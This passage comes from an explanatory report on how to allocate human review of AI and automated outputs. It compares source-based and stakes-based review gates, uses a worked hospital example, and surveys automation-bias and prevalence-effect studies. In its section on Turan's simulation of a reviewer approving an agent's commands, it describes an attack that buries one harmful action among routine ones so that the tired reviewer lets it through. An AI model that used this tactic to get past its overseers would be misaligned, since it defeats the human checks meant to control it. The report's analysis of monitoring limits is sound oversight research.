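where *t* is the time one review takes, and to read from the top until the time runs out. Reading the refund averts an expected $61, but if it takes ten minutes, that is $6 a minute. Reading the email averts $7 and takes one minute, so the email goes first. The rule is optimal if each review is short compared with the working day and the catch rate doesn't depend on what else is in the pile.

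A gate based only on component type is the best possible rule in the special case where outputs differ only in *p* and their source is the only information anyone has about *p*, while a gate based only on stakes and reversibility is best when outputs differ only in *L* × (1 − *r*).

When both the error rate and the harm from an error vary, reviewers can compare the ratio of the error rates with the ratio of the harms. The agent errs six times as often as the rule engine (3% against 0.5%). Other things being equal, an output from the rule engine therefore takes priority for review over one from the agent if an error in it would do more than six times as much harm.

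Some organisations already rank in roughly this way. In an account of its content moderation updated in November 2024, Meta lists three factors that determine which posts its reviewers see first: how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules. The first two are estimates of *L*, and the third is an estimate of *p*. Reviewers had previously spent most of their time on posts that users reported, which sorted the work by where the complaint came from. Meta says it made the change because too much of that time went to minor or clearly harmless posts, though it gives no figures for how much harm the new ranking prevents.

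The cost of a review is higher when other work is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts in a queue. Checking has diminishing returns, because each extra minute removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. The best policy in their model is to check a draft only if

*error risk > θ / (κ × K)*

where *K* is the loss from an error that escapes, *κ* measures how effective a unit of review time is, and *θ* is the cost of that time, including delay to everything behind the draft in the queue. This is the value formula rearranged, since it amounts to reviewing whenever risk times effectiveness times loss exceeds the cost of time.

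In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, drafts keep arriving at the same rate but become riskier. Riskier drafts take longer to check and cause more repair work, so the queue grows, *θ* rises, and the threshold moves from 11% to 33%. The team would previously have checked a draft with a 25% chance of error, but now passes it unchecked. In the model, this change is a rational response to congestion, not a result of carelessness or fatigue. The model uses the same *K* for every draft, but the formula also works with a separate *K* for each one. A draft whose failure would do ten times as much damage has a threshold one tenth as high, so a team that knows the stakes can keep checking its most dangerous work on a busy day.

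Errors that reviewers miss also create more work for the same people. In another of their examples, AI drafts reduce the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later needs repair. Tasks then wait longer than they would under fully manual work, unless the manual team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time. An estimate of *L* should therefore include repair time as well as harm.

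### A worked example

Suppose the outpatient office grows until the rule engine and the agent each produce 500 outputs a day. The numbers below are invented. A low-stakes error costs $20, a high-stakes error costs $5,000, and no losses can be recovered.

| Outputs | Number a day | Share wrong | Loss per error | Expected daily loss | Loss averted per review at an 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
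| Agent, high-stakes | 20 | 3% | $5,000 | $3,000 | $120 |
| Rule engine, high-stakes | 40 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Agent, low-stakes | 480 | 3% | $20 | $288 | $0.48 |
| Rule engine, low-stakes | 460 | 0.5% | $20 | $46 | $0.08 |

Without review, the office would lose an expected $4,334 a day. The loss per error differs by a factor of 250 and the error rate by a factor of only six, so both groups of high-stakes outputs rank above both groups of low-stakes ones.

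Now suppose the reviewer tires. The catch rate is 80% if they read up to 100 outputs in a day. Beyond that, it falls linearly to 30% at 500 outputs and stays at 30% above 500. Each day's rate applies to everything they read that day.

| What the reviewer reads | Reviews | Catch rate | Loss averted | Loss averted without fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agent outputs (component-type gate) | 500 | 30% | $986 | $2,630 |
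| All high-stakes outputs (consequence gate) | 60 | 80% | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| High-stakes agent outputs only (combined gate) | 20 | 80% | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 30% | $1,300 | $3,467 |

The consequence gate averts more than three times as much loss as the component-type gate, with 60 reviews instead of 500. If the reviewer never tired, the consequence gate would still avert more, but by $570 instead of about $2,200, so most of the gap comes from the assumption about fatigue. A milder assumption is that the catch rate for each output depends on how many the reviewer has already read, so the first 100 always get full attention. The component-type gate then averts about $1,970 if the outputs arrive in random order.

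The combined gate averts less in total than the consequence gate but more per review, $120 compared with $53. An office with time for only 20 reviews should therefore choose the combined gate. An office with time for 100 should review all 60 high-stakes outputs and 40 of the agent's low-stakes ones, which would avert about $3,219 in losses. It should stop there even if the reviewer is willing to continue, because reviewing one more of the agent's low-stakes outputs would avert only about 48 cents more, while lowering the reviewer's catch rate on the other 100 enough to cost about $5.

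The component-type gate can also work better if the reviewer reads fewer outputs. If the reviewer reads a random selection of the agent's 500 outputs, the best number to read is 370, which averts about $1,125 in losses. Beyond 370, the drop in the reviewer's attention outweighs the extra coverage.

This comparison assumes that someone has labelled the stakes correctly. If the labelling misses high-stakes outputs at random, it could miss 69% of them before the consequence gate and the component-type gate performed equally well. Without fatigue, that figure falls to 18%. But the misses may not be random. If they all fell on the agent's work, the consequence gate would fall behind once it missed 19 of the agent's 20 high-stakes outputs, which is less than a third of all 60. Without fatigue, it would fall behind after missing five. The comparison therefore depends on how often real classifiers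 miss consequential actions, which experiments on AI agents have begun to measure.

The example also assumes that a fresh reviewer has the same catch rate under both gates. Laboratory experiments have found that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Errors make up 3% of the outputs reviewed under the component-type gate but only 1.3% under the consequence gate, where the reviewer would see fewer than one a day. With a tireless reviewer, the component-type gate would perform better if rarity alone reduced the catch rate on high-stakes outputs from 80% to below 66%.

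### When source is the better guide

We can just as easily invent an office where allocating review by source works better. Suppose every error costs $200. The rule engine produces 900 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are wrong, and a newly installed agent produces 100, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewer has time to check 100 outputs a day and catches 80% of the errors in them.

Reading all of the agent's outputs averts $1,600 a day. Because the stakes are all equal, a gate based on stakes effectively selects outputs at random. Reading 100 outputs chosen this way averts about $174.

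The consequence gate works better in the first office because losses there vary far more than error rates, and the component-type gate works better in the second because only the error rates vary. An organisation can find out which office it resembles by measuring how much its own losses and error rates vary. The better choice may change over time. If the new agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, its outputs would deserve no more attention than the rule engine's, and a rule that still sent all of them to review would prevent only $16 a day in losses.

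### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) applies similar arithmetic to an agent that runs commands and edits files. Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled 125 possible actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard built from fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a reviewer.

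Allowing an action that should have been blocked carries a penalty of 50 units, allowing one that needed approval carries 5, and interrupting the reviewer with a safe action carries 1. Turan first scored the guard with these penalties without modeling reviewer fatigue, and the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer. That result depends partly on the 50-to-1 ratio, and Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change it.

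The simulation then adds a reviewer who tires:

*reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

Here *n* is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far and *C* is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, reliability falls two percentage points with each action, to 60% at the 45th and the minimum of 20% at the 65th. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through.

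| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending 64% to 72%, whatever the reviewer's capacity. Turan says that this curve follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet fitted it to real people approving agents' actions. The simulation therefore shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not at what point this happens for any actual team. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, so more danger would get through in practice.

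The result also depends on the order of the queue. The reviewer's reliability depends on an action's position, so an extra review makes only later reviews less reliable. If the reviewer could read the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would never let more dangerous actions through. A batch of overnight email drafts can be sorted this way, but sorting is hardly possible when an agent has to wait for an answer before taking its next step.

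Turan's reviewer also tires very fast. The most readily available comparison is a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive films. Turan's reviewer loses the same 12 points in six actions. The imaginary hospital reviewer loses about 12 points for every 100 extra outputs, which is close to the radiologists' rate, but the radiologists' figures don't justify extending that decline to 500 outputs. Reading a mammogram is also very different from approving a shell command.

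Turan used the same model to study an attack in which someone surrounds one harmful action with routine ones to tire the reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the guard sent 88% of routine actions to review, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. When the guard sent 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until there were about 100. Reviewing fewer routine actions therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it.

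Turan had a language model label the stakes of the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but if human reviewers disagree as much, a consequence gate will send quite different actions to review depending on who wrote its labels.

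### Learning to defer

Turan claims no new mechanism and credits the main ideas to research on learning to defer, in which a machine learns which decisions to make and which to leave to a person. An older approach, rejection learning, dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. A model that uses it gives no answer when its confidence is too low, and incurs a fixed penalty each time.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who would decide instead. In simplified notation, the system minimises the sum over all cases of

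*(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss*

where *s* is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it decides. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting an unusual, unpigmented form of melanoma. A rejection rule would send all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

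In the value formula, the model's uncertainty is *p*, and Madras and colleagues added something close to *d*. But deferral differs from review, because a person who receives a deferred case makes the decision from scratch, while a reviewer sees the machine's proposed answer and may be swayed by it. Results about deferral may therefore overstate what a reviewer would catch.

This early work had no limit on how many cases a person could take. If one expert were better than the machine and every colleague on every case, the best policy in theory would send that expert everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF that adds capacity limits and treats some mistakes as more serious than others. One model estimates how likely the machine is to be right on a case, and another estimates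 the same for each human expert. Both give more weight to the more serious mistakes. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once so that nobody exceeds their quota.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. In their central scenario, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost about one eighteenth as much as accepting a fraudulent one. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with existing methods. Because the test forced the system to divide flagged cases roughly equally among the nine analysts and the machine, it measures the benefit of matching cases to people but not of choosing how many cases people see.

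DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has handled and models the person's accuracy as rising briefly during a warm-up, then declining along an S-shaped curve. It learns by trial and error when to defer a case to the person and when to save their attention for a harder one later in the session, within a set limit on total workload.

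Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on image classification, measuring accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between person and machine. When the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 points with an expert who barely tired, 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points under rapid fatigue. Modelling fatigue therefore helped more when the expert tired faster. The experts were again simulated. FALCON still came out ahead when Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented fatigue curve with the radiologists' decline, the check that produced the mammogram figures above.

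*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) addresses congestion and novelty together. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send posts to review when their estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng show that this wastes review time, because the thresholds stay the same on quiet and busy days. Their algorithm sends a post to review when the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the expected delay that reviewing it would cause.

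The same algorithm also prioritizes some posts for what the machine can learn from them. The machine learns only from posts that people have reviewed, so its classifications remain uncertain for types of post that reviewers never see. When the uncertainty about a type is too high, the algorithm sends a post of that type to the front of the queue. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time, so that these posts don't crowd out urgent work. The model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, which is more optimistic than the catch rates in the hospital example.

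### Errors that outputs share

The value formula treats each output separately, but outputs from one system often fail together. Suppose the agent's 3% error rate comes from a fault that appears on 3% of days and makes all 500 of that day's outputs wrong. The expected daily loss is still $3,288. But if the office holds the agent's work until someone has read one output, that review averts $2,630, as much as a tireless reviewer would avert by reading all 500 when errors are independent. Three reviews avert about $3,260, provided that missing the fault in one review doesn't change the chance of missing it in the next.

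Real systems have both shared and independent errors, and the shared ones are a reason to read at least a few outputs from every source. A component-type gate that exempts the rule engine would never reveal a fault in the engine's rules. A consequence gate would likewise never reveal a fault in a system that produces only low-stakes outputs.

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one error in a simple calculation across many cases and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients reported with their tax records. The system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result differed from what the person had reported, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and correctly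 reported no income in the other half would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no income and were entitled to benefits. In Michigan, an automated system for unemployment insurance flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Review averts a loss only if someone with authority acts on what the reviewer finds. A small random sample checked against payslips would probably have exposed the Australian error within days, but the scheme might have continued anyway. It was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

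Shared errors also limit how far an organisation can replace human reviewers with a second AI model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency, and found it was stronger among more accurate models. This gives some support to sorting by type of component, since systems from different companies may make the same errors if they all use language models.

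### Small losses that add up

Low-stakes outputs account for only $334 of the $4,334 that the imaginary office loses each day. If each low-stakes error cost $200 instead of $20, they would account for $3,340 of $7,340, and the consequence gate would not reduce that $3,340 at all. The result of a stakes test also depends on whose losses are counted. In the Robodebt case, the average unlawful debt was at most about A$4,300, which is a very large sum to someone on welfare, but a government that reviewed only large debts might have let nearly all of them through.

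Financial auditors have long faced this problem, and PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit standard on sampling, combines two methods. The auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error an account can contain without misleading readers of the financial statements. The auditor may need to examine individually any item whose error alone could exceed this amount. For the rest, the auditor can take a sample in which every item has a chance of selection, and use the errors found to estimate the total for the whole group. In the standard's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 in overstatements, which implies about $60,000 in total. The auditor adds this estimate to the errors found in the individually examined items and compares the sum with the tolerable misstatement.

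The hospital could do the same with its low-stakes outputs. Reading one of them is worth 48 cents or less in itself, which hardly ever justifies a reviewer's time. But if a sample showed that the agent's small mistakes were costing the hospital $300 a day, the hospital could repair the agent and reduce the losses on every output.

### Errors that move to where nobody looks

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although the choice of gate may change it. If developers correct a system only on the outputs that people review, the system improves there and may get worse elsewhere without anyone noticing. If someone gains from an error getting through, errors may also shift towards the outputs that nobody reads. Either type of gate has this weakness if it leaves a predictable set of outputs unread. The standard remedy is to review a random sample from below the threshold, so that every output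 has some chance of review.

The US tax authority, the IRS, has worked this way for years. It selects most audits by estimated risk but also audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It uses the random audits to find new kinds of noncompliance, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that scores risk. Henderson and colleagues used past audit data to simulate a policy that always picked the returns with the highest predicted yield. The policy collected plenty of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of noncompliance in the whole population. Even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. But random audits also burden many people who have paid what they owe.

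In the imaginary office, the reviewer can read 100 outputs a day at full attention, and 60 of those are high-stakes. Spending the other 40 reviews on a random sample of all low-stakes outputs, instead of only on the agent's low-stakes outputs, costs only about $8 a day in errors that the reviewer would otherwise have caught. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would read 800 low-stakes outputs and catch about 11 errors. If the error rate below the threshold tripled, they would catch about 34, an increase the office could hardly miss.

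The office can use the same sample to check the stakes labels. If the labelling missed 30% of the high-stakes outputs, about 15 of the missed outputs would appear in the sample over those 20 days, whether or not they contained errors. The office could then estimate how close its labelling was to the 69% or 18% at which sorting by source would have done as well.

Random sampling is much less effective at detecting rare, expensive errors. If the reviewer found no errors of a particular kind in 800 outputs, the true rate of that error could still be almost 0.5%, or about four a day among the 940 low-stakes outputs. The office could tolerate that if each error cost $20, but if the four were mislabelled outputs that cost $5,000 each, it would lose $20,000 a day.

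## Laboratory experiments on people checking machine output

In the invented hospital example, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors they read. If real reviewers catch far fewer, neither gate helps much. The machine's answer may itself sway reviewers and make them miss more errors, and experiments with planted errors can measure how many more.

### Omission and commission

The distinction between errors of omission (missing what the machine missed) and errors of commission (following the machine when it is wrong) grew out of aviation research in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

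Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. They faced 100 events in a little more than an hour. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did, so they could respond correctly to every event by checking those instruments.

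The table shows the average number of correct responses. Any response to a silent event counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event. The last figure in the row for wrong instructions can be calculated from the totals.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
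| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, though the instruments contradicted them. They still did better overall. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without the aid outperformed the others, but in the NASA figures that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

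With the aid, the students responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer of the 12 it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way at every level of reliability, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about a fifth of the events. This estimate counts every error equally, so the aid would need to be more reliable if its errors fell on the most dangerous events.

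In the hospital, either gate can select a wrong email from the agent for review. But when the rule engine fails to warn about a dangerous prescription, a reviewer who reads only its warnings never sees the case. To catch these errors of omission, the hospital has to apply its gate to the prescriptions themselves, including those that the rule engine let through without a warning.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to errors of omission or commission, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Only training that explained the two kinds of error helped, and it reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 but did not reduce errors of omission. The second student in each pair shared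 the first student's display and also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result for pairs is little evidence about the EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately. It is, however, a reason to doubt that putting two busy reviewers on one queue would double the checking.

### How often advice misleads, and why

In 2012 Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias. The version in Goddard's doctoral thesis covers 74 studies and pools the four most similar healthcare studies. Clinicians who received incorrect advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who received no advice. The pooled risk was 26% higher with incorrect advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

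The 42% matters as much as the increase. The machines were wrong on cases that people also found hard, so a reviewer who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. Without a control group, counting how often people follow wrong advice overstates automation bias.

Researchers can also separate the two by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. In four studies that did so, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, the share of correct answers nevertheless rose from 29% to 50%. Goddard also found that people were more likely to follow incorrect advice when the screen displayed it prominently, and that they relied on advice more appropriately when each piece came with an up-to-date confidence level. So the hospital can change the share of errors its reviewers catch by changing how it presents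 advice, without changing the rule for what they review.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained these errors in terms of attention. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap because in both cases people direct their attention away from the information that would expose the error.

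One of Skitka's other studies supports this explanation. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble, in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. When shown both sources, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and trusted the computer more.

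If that is right, a reviewer needs a quick way to compare an output with its evidence. The hospital's reviewer can check a refund against a bill, but many judgments allow no such quick check. Judgments about medical images are the best-studied example.

### Radiologists and AI suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

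| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group chose the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI system was simulated, and real systems would rarely be wrong on 30% of 40 consecutive cases. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap combines the benefit of one with the harm of the other.

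*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids that last problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table covers the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | Scans rated unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|
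| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, though each group had too few readers to rule out a modest effect on experts in general. As in the mammography study, inexperienced readers were much easier to mislead.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, found a similar difference within a few years of training. The researchers gave the residents breast imaging cases with a language model's estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in one version of each case. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Their accuracy on the BI-RADS scale also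 fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the decline, while advanced residents performed about equally well with either version.

Those experiments mainly concern wrong findings, but a later mammography study tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cases less. This is the error of omission that Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts, in which people search less because the machine reported nothing wrong.

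These results make the hospital's 80% catch rate look optimistic for outputs that reviewers can check only against their own judgment. A lower catch rate makes both gates less useful, but it favours neither if the drop is the same for everything in the queue. The effect of experience is more useful to the hospital, because it can decide who reviews what. A reviewer with long experience of billing and none of prescribing will probably check the agent's refunds much better than the rule engine's warnings.

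### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

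Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with the flawed recommendations made a correct first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The 14-point average understates the loss on the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole loss came from the other three, averaging about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger still. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the errors harming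 one group and how much from sound advice helping the other.

The study shows that training in AI is not enough to protect doctors from AI errors. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three 2026 experiments with fictitious tissue samples and diseases, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. Training and warnings may therefore reduce the problem, but they do not come close to removing it.

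Automation bias also varies widely between groups. In a small 2026 experiment with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. In 2025, Küper and colleagues found that 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and little on AI overall. The dermatologists were specialists working on images from their own field, whereas the nurses read short descriptions of general practice cases. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, a smaller gap than most of the radiologists showed.

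All these participants might have been more careful with real patients. But a reviewer of a deployed system that errs on 3% of its outputs has far less reason for suspicion than doctors who received bad advice on half their cases, and could become less careful over months of mostly correct outputs. A 75-minute session can't show which effect is stronger.

### When errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

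When problems are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. A reviewer who has read 80 good emails in a row may spend less time on the next one, and may also explain away something odd in it.

Some misses in such experiments happen only because a volunteer presses the wrong key. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous response, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that with harder images the effect persisted even when volunteers could correct themselves. The hospital's reviewers can similarly usually reopen an email they approved too quickly, but only if they notice the mistake before the agent sends it.

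The effect also appears among professionals. Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. In a study published the same year, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a separate set, in which half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

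In contrast, David Gur and colleagues varied the frequency of abnormalities in chest X-rays between 2% and 28% in a 2003 study and found no significant effect on readers' overall accuracy. But their measure combined detection with false alarms, so it could stay the same if readers became more reluctant to report anything, missing more abnormalities but raising fewer false alarms.

A Swedish comparison, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), fits that explanation. Radiologists read a set of screening examinations to which the researchers had added many extra cancers. The radiologists who originally read the examinations in ordinary screening had detected markedly fewer of the cancers but had also raised markedly fewer false alarms. The study's readers also had no earlier images to compare, so rarity was not the only difference between the two settings.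 With AI support, the study's readers took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. The share of cancers they detected fell by 7%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%.

Fewer false alarms help when a needless intervention delays a patient's appointment, but they do little to make up for a missed error that costs $5,000. Reviewers of high-stakes outputs should be quick to object, but a queue of almost entirely correct outputs tends to make them slower to do so.

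In Wolfe's luggage experiment, each tenfold drop in prevalence added about 14 percentage points to the miss rate. At the same rate of decline, the drop in prevalence from 3% under the larger office's component-type gate to 1.3% under its consequence gate would reduce the catch rate from 80% to about 75%. That is still well above the 66% at which a tireless reviewer would do better under the component-type gate. This estimate is rough and could be well off, because searching images for tools is not much like reading emails. In an office where an agent erred on 10% of its outputs and the high-stakes queue came almost entirely from a system that erred on 0.1%, the difference in the catch rate would be about 28 points.

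The rarity of errors will also become a bigger problem as systems improve. If the agent's error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, the reviewer has a tenth as many errors to find and will probably miss a larger share of them.

Airports deal with this by projecting fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. If the hospital planted known-bad outputs to measure its catch rate, they would also raise prevalence. Adding six planted errors to the 60 high-stakes outputs would raise it from 1.3% to about 10%. If the luggage figures applied here, that would reduce the miss rate by about 12 percentage points and add a tenth to the reading. The reviewer would probably also stop more correct outputs. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer will learn to recognise which are planted.

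### Labels, stakes and accountability

None of these experiments compared reviewers' losses under a component-type gate with their losses under a consequence gate. The experimenter chose every case that a participant saw. Some experiments, however, varied what the reviewer knew about the source or what depended on the decision, as the gates also do.

A component-type gate tells reviewers that everything in their queue came from, say, a language model. If this made them more careful, the gate would raise the catch rate as well as select outputs with a higher error rate. The closest test is an eye-tracking study of software developers reviewing code labelled as written by a language model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the developers did not review the labelled code more thoroughly overall. They looked at it for longer at a time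 and changed how they read it, but their behaviour did not match their stated intentions. Looking for longer is not evidence of a higher catch rate, so the study does not support a hospital's relying on the label to make reviewers more careful.

Older experiments gave mixed results on whether people trust a computer more than another source. Goddard describes one from 2003 in which people were predisposed to trust an automated aid more than a human one. In another, from 2006, nurses checking drug infusions against orders missed errors in 38 of 72 cases when the orders were computer-generated and 29 of 72 when they were handwritten, a difference small enough to be chance. Printed orders also look tidier than handwritten ones, so even a clear difference could not be attributed to the source alone. In Skitka's aircraft study, students knew how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and it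 made no overall difference which one a recommendation came from.

That last result suggests an easy way to improve a component-type gate. A reviewer who sees only a label such as "AI-generated" has to guess how reliable the output is. The hospital could instead print the agent's measured error rate for that kind of request, along with the evidence needed to check the request. The students' task was easier than the hospital reviewer's, though, because they only had to choose between two sources after reading how reliable each one was.

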